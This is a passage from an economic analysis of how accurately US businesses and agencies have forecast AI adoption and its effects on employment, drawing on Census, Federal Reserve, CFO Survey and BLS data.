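The early 2025 figures come from the Federal Reserve (2026), and the fourth-quarter ones from TechInformed, a trade publication. The July figure comes from the office company WeWork's analysis of the Census data, as reported by Poets&Quants for Undergrads. The October figure comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Some of these are single readings and others are averages over several weeks, so gaps of less than a percentage point mean little. The first row compares readings only five months apart, but at the same pace, use would have reached about 5.7 percent after six months, still below the forecast.

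Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes* (2026), ran a fuller version of this test at the Bureau of Economic Analysis, the agency that calculates US gross domestic product. They found that businesses' forecasts were within 2 percentage points of actual use on average, though accuracy varied greatly between industries. Adoption was slower than expected at first, including in the period covered by the 6.6 percent forecast, which therefore seems to have been too high. Adoption was then briefly faster than expected, and later close to expectations.

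A forecast error of 2 percentage points is small when 20 percent of firms use AI but large when 5 percent do. The errors also look larger relative to the growth that firms were trying to predict. In September 2023, firms expected AI use to rise by 2.6 points, and it rose by 1.7 points in five months. In April 2026, they predicted only about half of the growth that followed.

Still, the forecasts were better than assuming no change, which would have missed by 1.7 points in February 2024, 4 points in July 2026 and about 5 points in October 2026. Extending the recent trend is a harder benchmark to beat. Use rose from 17.7 percent in January 2026 to 19.8 percent in early May, and at that pace it would have reached about 23 percent by early October. That is slightly closer to the actual figure than the businesses' forecast of 22 percent, although it uses a few weeks of extra data.

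The best evidence that businesses knew something that could not be inferred from the past trend dates from 2024. Nathan Goldschlag, who worked on the 2024 Census paper and later wrote about the survey for the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, shifted each forecast forward six months and plotted it against actual use. Expected use began to climb in August 2024, while actual use stayed on its old path. Actual use sped up at the beginning of 2025, about when the forecasts implied it would. Railway shippers in the 1920s and 1930s repeatedly missed such turning points. But this is one episode, and predicting faster growth in a rising series is easier than predicting a reversal.

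Highfill and Samuels describe a learning curve in which businesses became better at judging their own use of AI, but caution that they need a longer series to confirm it. The October 2026 figure gives reason to doubt it. Businesses were too optimistic in 2023 and too cautious in 2026, which could equally mean that they always expect moderate growth in AI use and are right when growth is moderate. TechInformed reports that finance and professional services firms had already underestimated their growth between late 2025 and spring 2026.

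#### Firms that were unsure

The published forecast counts firms that answered "do not know" as firms that will not use AI. In the winter of 2023–24, 22.9 percent of firms did not know whether they would use AI within six months, about twice the share that did not know whether they were already using it. Leaving out the unsure firms raises the estimate of use in February 2024 only from 5.4 to 6.0 percent, but it raises the forecast for the autumn from 6.6 to 8.6 percent. Adoption fell short of the lower forecast, so most of the unsure firms probably did not adopt AI in that time.

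Errors by individual firms can also cancel out. A firm that adopts AI without planning to can offset one that abandons its plan to adopt, much as unplanned hires in France made up for posts that employers never filled. Just over half of the firms that expected to use AI were already using it, so much of the forecast depended only on firms continuing to use it. About one in seven users expected to stop. Each business answers again after 24 weeks, so researchers with access to the individual replies could check whether the firms that planned to adopt AI were the ones that did.

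### The change of wording in 2025

Until the autumn of 2025, the Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". A furniture maker that used a chatbot to write its advertisements could reasonably answer no. In November the Bureau began asking about use "in any of its business functions", so the same firm would count as a user.

The measured share of firms using AI rose from about 10 percent to 17.3 percent when the Census Bureau changed the wording of its question. A federal government shutdown had stopped the survey for three two-week periods, so some of the increase could be real growth during that gap. But use under the old wording had risen by about 6 points in two years, according to the Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026). At that pace, two months would account for about half a point of the increase. The St.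 Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* treats the change in wording as a natural experiment and attributes the increase to uses in marketing, administration and finance that the old question missed.

Forecasts therefore have to be scored separately before and after the question changed. In the last months of the old series, about 14 percent of firms expected to use AI within six months. By spring 2026 the published rate was 17 to 20 percent, but the old question was narrower, so joining the two series would wrongly suggest that firms had badly underestimated adoption. The last half-year of forecasts under the old wording, which includes the steepest rise in expectations in that series, cannot be scored at all. Multiplying the old figures by a constant would not fix the problem, because the size of the jump varied by industry and the gap between large and small firms was wider under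 the new question.

An executive order of September 2026 introduced "super intelligence" as the federal government's term for AI, and the programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, reports that the change has affected the Bureau. If the Bureau put that term in the question, a manager whose firm uses a chatbot might well answer no, which could cause another break in the data.

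### Weighting by workers, and other surveys

The headline rate counts every firm equally, regardless of size. The employee-weighted rate, which is the share of workers at firms using AI, rose from about 4.5 percent in September 2023 to nearly 9 percent in February 2024, compared with a forecast of about 10 percent. In the winter of 2025–26, the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. Willison calculated from the Census data that 40.7 percent of firms with at least 250 workers used AI by October 2026.

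Figures weighted by employment are more useful for judging how many workers AI might affect, but they are less precise. The Bureau does not give large firms a higher chance of selection, so the answers of relatively few big employers dominate the result. Large firms are also more likely to be unsure about their AI use. In the winter of 2023–24, the 8 percent of firms that were unsure about both their current and future use employed 18.8 percent of workers.

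These problems make small changes hard to interpret. In November 2025, The Economist's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated that the weighted share had fallen by one point, to 11 percent, and called demand for AI "surprisingly flimsy". That figure came from the old question, about using AI to produce goods and services. Use at the largest firms was rising under the new question in 2026, so any dip did not last.

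Other measures are much higher than the Census rate, for several reasons.

| Measure | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey, firms using AI | Winter 2025–26 | 18% |
| Census survey, weighted by employees | Winter 2025–26 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI for work, Real-Time Population Survey | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers using AI in their jobs, Gallup | Second quarter of 2026 | 52% |
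| Businesses paying for AI, card-spending data | September 2026 | over 50% |

Semafor's *More US employees are using AI, poll finds* (2026) reports Gallup's finding that only 15 percent of workers used AI daily. The spending figure is from FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), which uses data from Ramp, a payment-card company whose customers may not resemble American businesses in general. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of executives in which 69 percent of firms used AI.

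Part of the gap arises because the surveys have different respondents. In 2023 the consultancy McKinsey reported that 55 percent of its respondents' organisations used AI, while the Census rate was below 4 percent. Bonney and colleagues point out that McKinsey's respondents came disproportionately from technology companies and apparently included no construction firms. Most American firms are small, and many are builders, hairdressers or restaurants.

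Workers may also use AI without their employer's knowledge. In the winter of 2025–26, firms with 41 percent of all workers told the Bureau that their staff used AI in their tasks. In November, 41 percent of workers reported using generative AI. If the firms' answers were accurate, the two figures would match only if every worker at those firms used it. More likely, some managers at other firms did not know that their staff used AI, although the surveys also differ in the workers they cover.

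These disagreements make it uncertain how many firms use AI, but they matter less for judging the forecasts' accuracy, because the same kinds of respondents answer both Census questions using the same definition.

### What firms said about headcount

The Bureau has twice added a longer set of questions on AI, from December 2023 to February 2024 and from November 2025 to February 2026. It asked firms how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months and, in the first round, what they expected in the next six. *The Impact of AI on the Workforce*, by Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, gives the answers from the first round. *AI and Employment*, by the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), compares the reported effects from both rounds.

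| Effect of AI on total employment | Increase | Decrease | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, winter 2023–24 | 2.8% | 2.6% | 94.6% |
| Expected in the next six months, winter 2023–24 | 6.5% | 6.1% | 87.4% |
| Reported, winter 2025–26 | 2.3% | 2.0% | 95.7% |

Firms expected both increases and decreases in headcount due to AI to more than double within six months. The Bureau did not repeat the question in the summer of 2024, so the forecast cannot be checked exactly. But even two years later, the share of firms reporting a cut was a third of the share that had expected one. Managers overestimated how often AI would increase their headcount as well as how often it would reduce it.

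The comparison doesn't account for growth in the number of firms using AI. The percentages for 2023–24 refer to firms using AI, which were about 5 percent of all firms, so about 0.13 percent of all firms reported a cut. If the 2.0 percent for 2025–26 also refers to users, who were by then 18 percent of firms, the share of all firms reporting a cut was about 0.36 percent, which is still small but nearly three times as high. Part of that increase comes from the broader definition of use, which added firms that use AI only lightly.

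Firms judged the effect on tasks better. In 2023–24, 26.6 percent of AI users said that AI did work their employees had previously done, and among those, 15.4 percent said it had replaced a moderate or large number of tasks. Firms expected that share to rise to 20.8 percent, but by 2025–26 it was 29 percent. Even so, these firms still rarely reported a change in total employment.

Managers therefore forecast their adoption of AI far better than its effect on their workforce, just as employers elsewhere did best when predicting what they had already decided. To answer the headcount question, they also have to guess how many people they would have employed without AI. Many who are unsure may choose "no change", as Hartle suspected Canadian employers did.

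### From adoption to jobs

Total employment can also stay the same while the kinds of people employed change. If four junior analysts leave a firm and it hires four experienced ones in their place, it can truthfully report no change. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records to detect this kind of shift. It found no widespread job loss among millions of US workers up to June 2026. But in occupations exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with that of their less exposed peers. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The Census answers and the payroll data are therefore consistent, but the payroll data would be much more informative for a student choosing a career.

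The headcount answers also exclude firms that don't use AI. A firm that uses AI may win customers from a rival and hire people, while the rival cuts jobs because of what looks like an ordinary loss of business. Bonney and colleagues acknowledge that their results leave out such effects.

A correct forecast of adoption also gives officials little information about how much work AI does, because a firm counts as a user whether one employee drafts emails with it or the whole claims department depends on it. In 2025–26, 57 percent of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms using AI in more functions, or investing more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report job cuts. Workers' use of AI in their own tasks was not significantly linked to cuts after controlling for those two factors. These are correlations,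 and firms already planning to cut costs may adopt AI more widely. Still, the results suggest that officials would learn more about jobs from a forecast of how many functions will use AI than from a forecast of how many firms will use it.

Firms' reasons for adopting AI have also been a poor guide to its effect on labour. Highfill and Samuels compared the motives that early adopters gave for 2016–18 with later data on their industries. In industries where automating labour was a more common motive, the use of capital rose, but labour's contribution to output growth did not fall by a statistically significant amount relative to other industries. The industry data are coarse, and the AI of 2016–18 was far less capable than today's.

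Six-month forecasts also cannot be combined into a long-term one. In the winter of 2023–24, about 81 percent of firms that did not expect to use AI said it was not applicable to their business, and only about 6.5 percent of all firms expected to be using it by the following summer or autumn. By September 2025, 10 percent were using it, as measured with the same question wording. Some firms that had not expected to use AI, or had not known whether they would, must have adopted it later.

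## Executives' forecasts of what AI will do to headcount

The Census Bureau asked firms only once how they expected AI to change their headcount, but the Federal Reserve Bank of New York has asked about AI layoffs every August since 2024. Two other groups of economists have asked executives by what percentage AI will grow or shrink their own workforce. So far, only the forecasts from the New York Fed's surveys have passed their target dates.

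### AI layoffs in the New York region

The New York Fed surveys manufacturers and service firms every month and adds special questions four or five times a year (*Regional Business Surveys*). The service survey covers New York, northern New Jersey and south-western Connecticut. It had 190 responses in December 2025 (*Business Leaders Survey*, 2025).

Economists at the bank publish the AI results on its research blog, Liberty Street Economics. *AI and the Labor Market* (2024) reports the first round. The economists asked firms that used AI whether they had hired, laid off or retrained workers because of it in the past six months. They also asked firms that planned to use AI what they expected to do in the next six. *Are Businesses Scaling Back Hiring Due to AI?* (2025) and *Businesses Are Using AI to Transform Work, Not Cut Jobs* (2026) report the later rounds. The table gives service firms'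 answers as a share of those using AI or planning to use it.

| Change made because of AI | Reported, Aug 2024 | Expected, Aug 2024 | Reported, Aug 2025 | Expected, Aug 2025 | Reported, Aug 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laid off workers | 10% | 12% | 1% | 13% | 4% |
| Hired fewer workers | not asked | not asked | 12% | nearly 25% | 15% |
| Hired more workers | 5% | 19% | 11% | 10–15% | 13% |
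| Retrained workers | 24% | 53% | just over a third | nearly half | just over a third |

In two successive years, 12 or 13 percent of firms using AI expected to lay off workers in the next six months. A year after each forecast, 1 percent and then 4 percent said they had laid off workers in the previous six months. The forecasts and reports cover different periods. Firms surveyed in August 2024 were forecasting layoffs through February 2025, while those surveyed in August 2025 were reporting layoffs since February, so the bank never asked about the half-year that the forecast covered. Firms could have made the expected layoffs in the autumn and winter and then almost stopped, but they would have had to do this two years in a row while their use of AI was rising.

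A simple benchmark assumes that each share will stay at the level firms have just reported. It would have missed the layoff share by 9 points in 2025 and 3 points in 2026, compared with 11 and 9 points for the firms' own expectations. The benchmark was closer in six of the seven comparisons the table allows, and the seventh (hiring more workers in 2026) is too close to call.

The rise in layoffs from 1 to 4 percent of service firms using AI is weak evidence of a trend because it involves very few firms. If about 190 service firms answered each August, roughly 76 used AI in 2025 and 116 in 2026, so the number reporting layoffs rose from about one to about five. The gap between expected and reported layoffs is more reliable because it appeared in both years.

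These shares are also percentages of a growing group, the service firms that use AI, which made up 25 percent of all service firms in 2024, 40 percent in 2025 and 61 percent in 2026. Firms reporting AI layoffs made up 2.5 percent of all service firms in 2024, 0.4 percent in 2025 and 2.4 percent in 2026. Firms expecting layoffs made up 3.8 percent in 2024 and 5.7 percent in 2025.

Firms overestimated layoffs even though AI spread faster than they had expected. In August 2025, 40 percent of service firms used AI, and 44 percent expected to be using it within six months. A year later, 61 percent were using it.

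Manufacturers predicted layoffs more accurately than hiring. None expected layoffs, and none reported any. In 2025, 10 to 15 percent expected to hire workers because of AI, but in 2026 none said they had.

### Executives in four countries

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov and colleagues asked nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. Central banks ran three of the surveys, and Macquarie University ran the Australian one. Most respondents were chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. The American and British panels don't pay participants, so impostors have little reason to join.

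The executives reported how adopting AI had affected headcount in their business over the past three years and how they expected it to affect headcount over the next three. They chose among five answers, from a fall of more than 5 percent to a rise of more than 5 percent.

More than 90 percent of executives reported that AI had had no effect on headcount so far, and the average effect was about zero. For the future, 63 percent expected no effect, 18 percent expected a cut of less than 5 percent, and 8 percent expected a larger cut. On average, the executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7 percent, or about 1.75 million jobs across the four countries by 2028. British executives expected a cut of 1.4 percent and Americans 1.2 percent, while Germans and Australians expected smaller effects.

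The average depends on how Yotzov and colleagues turned the answers into numbers. They counted every cut of more than 5 percent as 7.5 percent, although an executive who chose that answer might have meant 6 percent or 50. If the 8 percent of firms that chose it expected to cut 20 percent on average, the overall forecast would be a fall of about 1.7 percent instead of 0.7.

Nobody can check this forecast until about the end of 2028. Yotzov and colleagues argue that it deserves trust because executives on the American and British panels have been good at forecasting their firms' sales and employment a year ahead. But one of their charts shows that for each extra percentage point of employment growth firms expected, actual growth was only about 0.47 points higher, so firms that forecast unusually large changes typically saw changes about half as large. The chart also covers total employment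 growth over one year, not the part due to AI, which firms do not record.

Britain offers an early, very rough check because the Bank of England's panel first answered the questions between February and April 2025. Executives then expected AI to cut employment by 0.8 percent over three years, which at an even pace would be about 0.2 percent by the end of 2025. When the panel answered again that winter, executives estimated that AI had cut employment by 0.14 percent over the whole of the past three years. That is slightly less than an even pace would imply, though firms may have expected the cuts to come late in the period.

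The forecasts for particular industries are harder to believe. The largest expected cuts in headcount in Britain were in wholesale and retail (2 percent) and in hotels and restaurants (1.8 percent). Yet hotels and restaurants expected much smaller productivity gains than information firms, which expected 2.8 percent. If a restaurant expects to serve as many customers with fewer staff, it should also expect higher sales per worker. Managers in these industries may have been thinking of cost pressures largely unrelated to AI.

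### The CFO Survey

The CFO Survey's first questions were about automation in general. The Richmond Fed's *What Landing?* (2024) reports that in early 2024, close to 40 percent of firms that had automated tasks said automation had led them to slow hiring, leave posts empty or lay off staff. The figure does not separate these three responses, which have very different consequences for workers, or distinguish AI from other automation.

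The next quarter's survey also covered AI. The Richmond Fed's *The Productivity Implications of How CFO Survey Firms are Using AI* (2024) reports that about 20 percent of firms had adopted labour-saving AI in the past year and more than 30 percent intended to in the next. Among large firms with plans to automate, 76 percent expected to use AI "to replace employees", in the words of the trade publication CFO Dive. But the automation question, as printed in the Atlanta Fed's *Do Firms Expect Growth in Prices to Persist* (2024), was about "tasks previously completed by employees", and a firm that automates a task such as invoicing may keep the clerk who used to do it.

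Eighteen months later, the economists behind the survey asked executives how their firm's use of AI had affected its total employment over the past 12 months and what effect they expected over the next 12. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), they collected 603 answers from the survey's panel, a response rate of 24 percent, or 45 percent among executives who had answered recently. They added 145 answers from other groups of finance executives. The median firm had 118 employees.

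They reported essentially no effect for 2025. For 2026 they expected a small fall, which the economists weighted to represent the American economy.

| Sector | Expected effect of AI on jobs in 2026 | Jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | −1.20% | −111,000 |
| High-skill services | −0.51% | −272,000 |
| Manufacturing and construction | −0.26% | −58,000 |
| Low-skill services | −0.12% | −62,000 |
| All | −0.37% | −502,000 |

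The 95 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 78,000 to 925,000 jobs lost. It accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the executives' forecasts. Firms with at least 500 workers expected AI to reduce headcount by 0.7 percent, while small firms expected it to increase headcount slightly. The survey's answer bands may hide some cuts, because the economists counted any change below 1 percent as zero. A company with 10,000 workers that laid off 90 because of AI would have added nothing to the total.

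American executives in low-skill services, such as shops, hotels and restaurants, expected AI to cause almost no change in headcount over one year, while British executives in the same industries expected some of the largest cuts over three years. The technology is the same in both countries, although wages and labour laws differ, so at least some of these executives were probably guessing.

Executives also meant less by "replace" than the word suggests. When Baslandze and colleagues asked which roles AI had replaced or would replace, 44 percent of firms named some. Those firms expected AI to cut their total employment in 2026 by an average of only 0.55 percent.

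Executives also expected routine clerical jobs to fall by 2.2 percentage points as a share of their workforce within three years. That is more than three times as fast as the decline in office and administrative support across the United States, where its share of employment fell by about 2 points in the decade to 2024. The two categories differ somewhat, but official statistics will show by 2028 whether clerical work is shrinking as quickly as executives expected.

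### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

When a company announces job cuts and names AI as the cause, that explanation is harder to check than a survey forecast because it depends on a judgement about how many people the company would have employed without AI.

Suppose an insurer cuts 100 of its 400 claims clerks and says that software now does their work. If it also received 20 percent fewer claims that year, it would have needed only 320 clerks with the old methods, so 80 of the job losses would be due to the loss of business and 20 to AI. To separate the two, an outsider would need to know how many claims each clerk handled before and after the cut, and whether the insurer had moved any of the work to contractors or to another country. It would also help to know whether rivals without the software made similar cuts. If the insurer announces only a number and a cause, outsiders can't make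 this calculation, and anyone who tallies announced layoffs by stated reason will attribute all 100 to AI.

How heavily a company uses AI helps in judging its claim that AI eliminated jobs. In the New York region in 2026, only about 5 percent of service firms described AI as a major strategic investment, and at the median service firm using AI, 17 percent of workers used it. If a company has spent little on AI and few of its staff use it, a claim that AI eliminated a tenth of its jobs needs explaining. Software that handles customer calls on its own would be a good explanation, since it can replace staff without any worker using it.

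Executives often give reasons other than AI for reducing headcount when they answer in private. The Richmond Fed's *CFOs Concerned About Inflation, Cost Pressures* (2026) reports a jump in the number of firms laying off workers in the second quarter of 2026. Of the firms that were laying off workers or leaving posts empty, 57.1 percent cited uncertainty about demand.

Announced layoffs can also understate AI's effect. A company that stops replacing clerks who resign has nothing to announce.

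### Why executives expected more layoffs

Reduced hiring is probably a large part of the explanation. A firm with 1,000 workers that loses 10 percent of them each year will have about 300 departures in three years. It could reduce its workforce by 1.2 percent, the cut that American executives expected, by leaving 12 of those posts empty. British executives who expected AI to reduce employment said that about two-thirds of the reduction would come from hiring fewer people. Service firms in New York were almost four times as likely to report hiring fewer workers because of AI as to report laying any off. This fits the payroll evidence that young people in occupations exposed to AI have fared worse than experienced workers.

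But firms also overestimated their hiring freezes. In 2025 nearly a quarter of the New York service firms planning to use AI expected to hire fewer people because of it. A year later, 15 percent said they had, and 13 percent said they had hired more. Hiring freezes can explain why layoffs are rare, but not why firms overestimated both layoffs and freezes.

Delay may account for some of the rest. Firms can buy AI subscriptions in a day but need much longer to reorganise a department around them. Baslandze and colleagues found a possible sign of this delay. Finance chiefs said AI had raised output per worker by 1.8 percent in 2025, but their answers about revenue and employment implied a gain of only 0.6 percent. The same calculation gives 1.8 percent for 2026, so the gains that executives felt in one year may reach the accounts in the next. This evidence is only suggestive, because the 2026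 figure is a forecast and the executives may equally have overestimated AI's effect in 2025.

Executives' distance from the work explains their forecasts less well than it first appears to. The executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for about 1.5 hours a week, barely less than the 1.8 hours American employees averaged, though 28 percent of the executives did not use it at all. Yet employees made the opposite forecast, that AI would raise employment at their firm by 0.5 percent in three years. Employees see more of the tasks that software handles badly, but they know less about budgets and have good reason to hope that their jobs are safe. A better test would be whether executives who use AI heavily forecast more accurately than those who do not.

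Executives may also blame AI for layoffs to please investors, who probably prefer a company that cuts staff because it has become more efficient to one that cuts staff because sales have fallen. This motive is plausible for public announcements, but it cannot explain much of why executives in surveys expected more layoffs than they made, since they answered in confidence and many run small firms with no outside shareholders. Overconfidence, which finance chiefs have also shown in forecasting the stock market, could explain that error.

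### Whether the forecasts are early or wrong

Executives who expect job cuts can reasonably reply that the cuts will come, but later than they forecast. Use of AI among New York service firms has more than doubled since 2024, but most of their workers still do not use it, and three-quarters of service firms describe their investment as minimal to modest. If AI reduces headcount only once it is part of most people's work, it is too early to see much of an effect. The AI systems that firms can buy are also far more capable than those available when the New York Fed first asked firms about AI.

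British executives have become more pessimistic about jobs as they have gained experience with AI. Between early 2025 and the following winter, their average use of AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week, and the cut in headcount they expected over three years grew from 0.8 to 1.4 percent. If the early forecasts had been only hype, executives might have lowered them as they used AI more. But they could also have been responding to growing news coverage of AI, and the survey cannot separate the two influences.

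The executives who gave percentages also predicted a much smaller effect than the public debate might suggest. A fall of 0.7 percent in three years is about 0.2 percent a year, which would be hard to see in a firm's total headcount and is compatible with almost no measurable effect so far. In the second quarter of 2026, finance chiefs expected full-time employment at their own firms to grow by an average of 3.6 percent during the year, several times the AI effect they had forecast.

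The evidence that the predicted effects were only delayed is weaker for layoffs. In 2026, 4 percent of AI-using service firms reported layoffs, which is higher than in 2025 but lower than in 2024, and only a third of the share that firms had expected to see by early 2025. An executive whose six-month forecast comes true after three years may have been right about the technology, but an agency that used the forecast to schedule retraining would have spent the money too soon.

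The next surveys can help settle whether the forecasts were merely early. Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat theirs twice a year, so the executives who forecast a 0.4 percent cut for 2026 can soon report what happened. If the forecasts were early, the share of AI-using New York service firms that report AI layoffs should keep rising towards 12 or 13 percent. If it stays near 4 percent while AI spreads to most of their workers, delay will no longer be a good explanation.

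## How US official projections have treated AI since 2023

BLS has no separate method for AI. It handles AI as it once handled word processors and bar-code readers, mostly by changing staffing patterns, which are each occupation's share of an industry's jobs. A new AI tool therefore changes the published figures only when analysts decide that it will change those shares.

### How analysts decide

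Generative AI, which produces text, code and images, is so new that it barely appears in past staffing patterns. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also cannot research roughly 800 occupations in equal depth every year. *Projecting AI Impacts on Employment*, a BLS staff poster, explains how analysts chose which occupations to focus on. They started with exposure scores, which are researchers' ratings of how much AI could help with each occupation's work. BLS first used scores by Edward Felten and colleagues and later updated them with scores by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues.

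Analysts used the scores only to choose which occupations to examine. They then did their usual research on those occupations and considered whether AI would let fewer people do the same work, and whether it would also increase demand for what those people produce. They changed the staffing patterns only where they found convincing evidence.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes a reason for each change it makes to an occupation's projected share of employment. For 2024–34, it lowered the share of claims adjusters in every industry because it expected software and AI to "automate much of this work". It raised the share of training specialists because employers would need to teach staff to use AI. It also lowered the share of computer programmers, but attributed this to general automation and the movement of programming tasks to other computer occupations.

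Machovec, Rieley and Rolen (2025), in *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections*, defend this caution with two precedents. In the 2010s, BLS made no adjustment for driverless trucks, and the number of truck drivers kept rising. A decade earlier, it did adjust for digital cameras. It projected that the number of photographic process workers, who develop film, would fall by 23.6 percent from 2004 to 2014, although past data did not yet show a decline.

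The trucking case supports waiting for evidence, but the film case is less reassuring than the three economists suggest. Employment there fell 67 percent, from 86,300 to 28,800, so the projection of about 66,000 was more than twice the actual figure. BLS had convincing evidence and acted on it early, but still adjusted its projection far too little, as it had with typists.

BLS also assumes, as it usually does, that technology will advance at its past pace. In its August 2026 factsheet, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, it defended this assumption partly by arguing that employers and workers need time to learn how to use a new technology. But it added that recent developments in AI "have raised the prospect" of faster progress than before. Machovec and colleagues had said only that the future might always differ from the past. BLS still kept the assumption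 for its 2025–35 projections, so the warning did not change them.

### The 2025 case studies

Machovec and colleagues explained how BLS treated particular occupations in its 2023–33 projections, using information available in June 2024. The table gives their main reasons, but the reason for customer service staff comes from the poster.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2023–33 | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
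| Car damage appraisers | −9.2% | AI can estimate repair costs from photographs |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | Chatbots sort inquiries, so fewer staff can help more customers |
| Claims adjusters | −4.4% | Drones photograph damage and AI drafts the payout estimate |
| Credit analysts | −3.9% | AI combines financial data into ratings faster |
| Paralegals and legal assistants | +1.2% | AI searches and summarises documents |
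| Lawyers | +5.2% | Lawyers must still check AI's work and advise clients |
| Civil engineers | +6.5% | Regulations require an engineer to approve the work |
| Database administrators | +8.2% | Firms need better data systems before they can use AI |
| Personal financial advisers | +17.1% | Older clients are less likely to trust automated advice |
| Software developers | +17.9% | Cheaper software raises demand, and firms need people to build AI systems |
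| All occupations | +4.0% | |

The projection for software developers depends on demand. If AI doubled what each developer produces, customers would have to buy 136 percent more software for the number of developers to grow by 17.9 percent. Machovec and colleagues acknowledged that productivity might grow faster than demand, but saw "no clear evidence" that it would. They had no historical data on AI to settle the question. Under BLS's rule, such uncertainty favours the existing trend, which for developers was strong growth.

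The job losses BLS projects are small compared with the changes in the work it describes. It projected that claims adjusters would lose 18,200 of 356,100 jobs, or 5.1 percent, between 2024 and 2034, although it expected AI to automate much of what they do. Losses could stay that small if insurers adopt the software slowly or receive many more claims. BLS does not publish the adoption rate it assumes, so if the projection turns out wrong, outsiders cannot tell which part of the reasoning failed.

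BLS has already reversed one of these judgements. Machovec and colleagues expected AI to increase demand for database administrators because many firms have outdated data systems. In the next round, BLS lowered the occupation's share of jobs because automation and other computer staff were taking over its tasks. By the 2025–35 round, it projected no growth. The original argument was plausible, but the quick reversal suggests there was little evidence for it.

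### Revisions since 2023

BLS publishes new projections every year, so its changing view of AI should show up in the revisions. The 2023–33 figures below come mostly from *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2023–33* (Colato, Ice and Laycock, 2024). The later figures come from BLS's 2024–34 overview and 2025–35 release. Computer programmers mainly write code, while software developers also design the software.

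| Projected change | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All occupations | +4.0% | +3.1% | +3.5% |
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +12.9% | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Computer occupations only | +11.7% | +8.6% | +5.7% |
| Software developers | +17.9% | +15.8% | +10.2% |
| Computer programmers | −9.6% | decline | −7.3% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +4.2% | +2.8% | +1.5% |
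| Office and administrative support | −3.5% | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| Customer service representatives | −5.0% | −5.5% | −5.3% |

The 5.7 percent for computer occupations comes from adding up BLS's figures for the 15 occupations in that group. BLS previously projected 5.61 million jobs in the group for 2033, and it now projects 5.32 million for 2035.

Changes in total projected employment have little to do with AI, because the total follows the projected labour force. BLS attributes the slow growth to an ageing population that is growing more slowly. Population projections also depend on immigration, and errors in them can be large. *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2022–32* (2023) projected 169.1 million jobs in 2032, but the economy had 170.0 million by 2024. Higher immigration than expected is a likely cause, though BLS's employment totals alone cannot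 confirm it.

Dividing an occupation's projected growth factor by that of all jobs gives the projected change in its share of employment. For software developers in 2025–35 the result is 1.102 ÷ 1.035, or 1.065, so BLS expects their share to rise by 6.5 percent.

| Projected change in share of all jobs | 2023–33 | 2024–34 | 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and mathematical occupations | +8.5% | +6.8% | +3.7% |
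| Software developers | +13.4% | +12.4% | +6.5% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +0.2% | −0.3% | −1.9% |
| Office and administrative support | −7.3% | −6.8% | −7.2% |
| Customer service representatives | −8.7% | −8.3% | −8.5% |

The outlook for office and customer service work, the usual examples of jobs at risk from AI, has barely changed relative to the economy. Almost all of the downgrade fell on computer and creative work. The division is approximate because population changes also affect the mix of jobs. For example, an older population needs more nurses, which reduces every other occupation's share.

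AI probably explains some of the downgrade. In the August 2026 factsheet, BLS named computer and mathematical occupations and the arts and media group among those where it concentrated its AI-related changes. It also wrote in the 2025–35 release that generative AI may limit demand for some creative jobs.

But between the first two rounds, BLS also cut projected growth in computer systems design, an industry that employs many developers, from 19.5 to 15.8 percent. In its published reasons for 2024–34, BLS mentions only rising demand for developers. Colato and colleagues wrote that BLS's projections cannot isolate the effect of a single technology, so nobody outside BLS can calculate how much of the fall from 17.9 to 10.2 percent was due to AI. BLS could show this by also publishing projections without its AI adjustments.

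AI has raised some projections too. BLS expects jobs at firms that provide computing infrastructure and web hosting to grow by 25.1 percent by 2035, up from 19.5 percent in the 2023–33 round. It expects utilities to be the fastest-growing sector, partly because data centres need so much electricity. It also expects the number of data scientists to rise by 34.6 percent.

### The exposure categories of 2026

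With its 2025–35 projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) released a new table that sorts 831 occupations into four groups, from low to very high AI exposure. The table combines five outside sources, according to the BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*.

| Source | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten uses of AI relate to the abilities an occupation needs, as rated by survey respondents |
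| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes, as rated by experts and by GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same question, as rated by GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Massenkoff and McCrory, of the AI company Anthropic | Which work tasks people and software use its Claude models for |
| Tomlinson and colleagues, of Microsoft | Which work activities people use its Copilot assistant for, and how often it succeeds |

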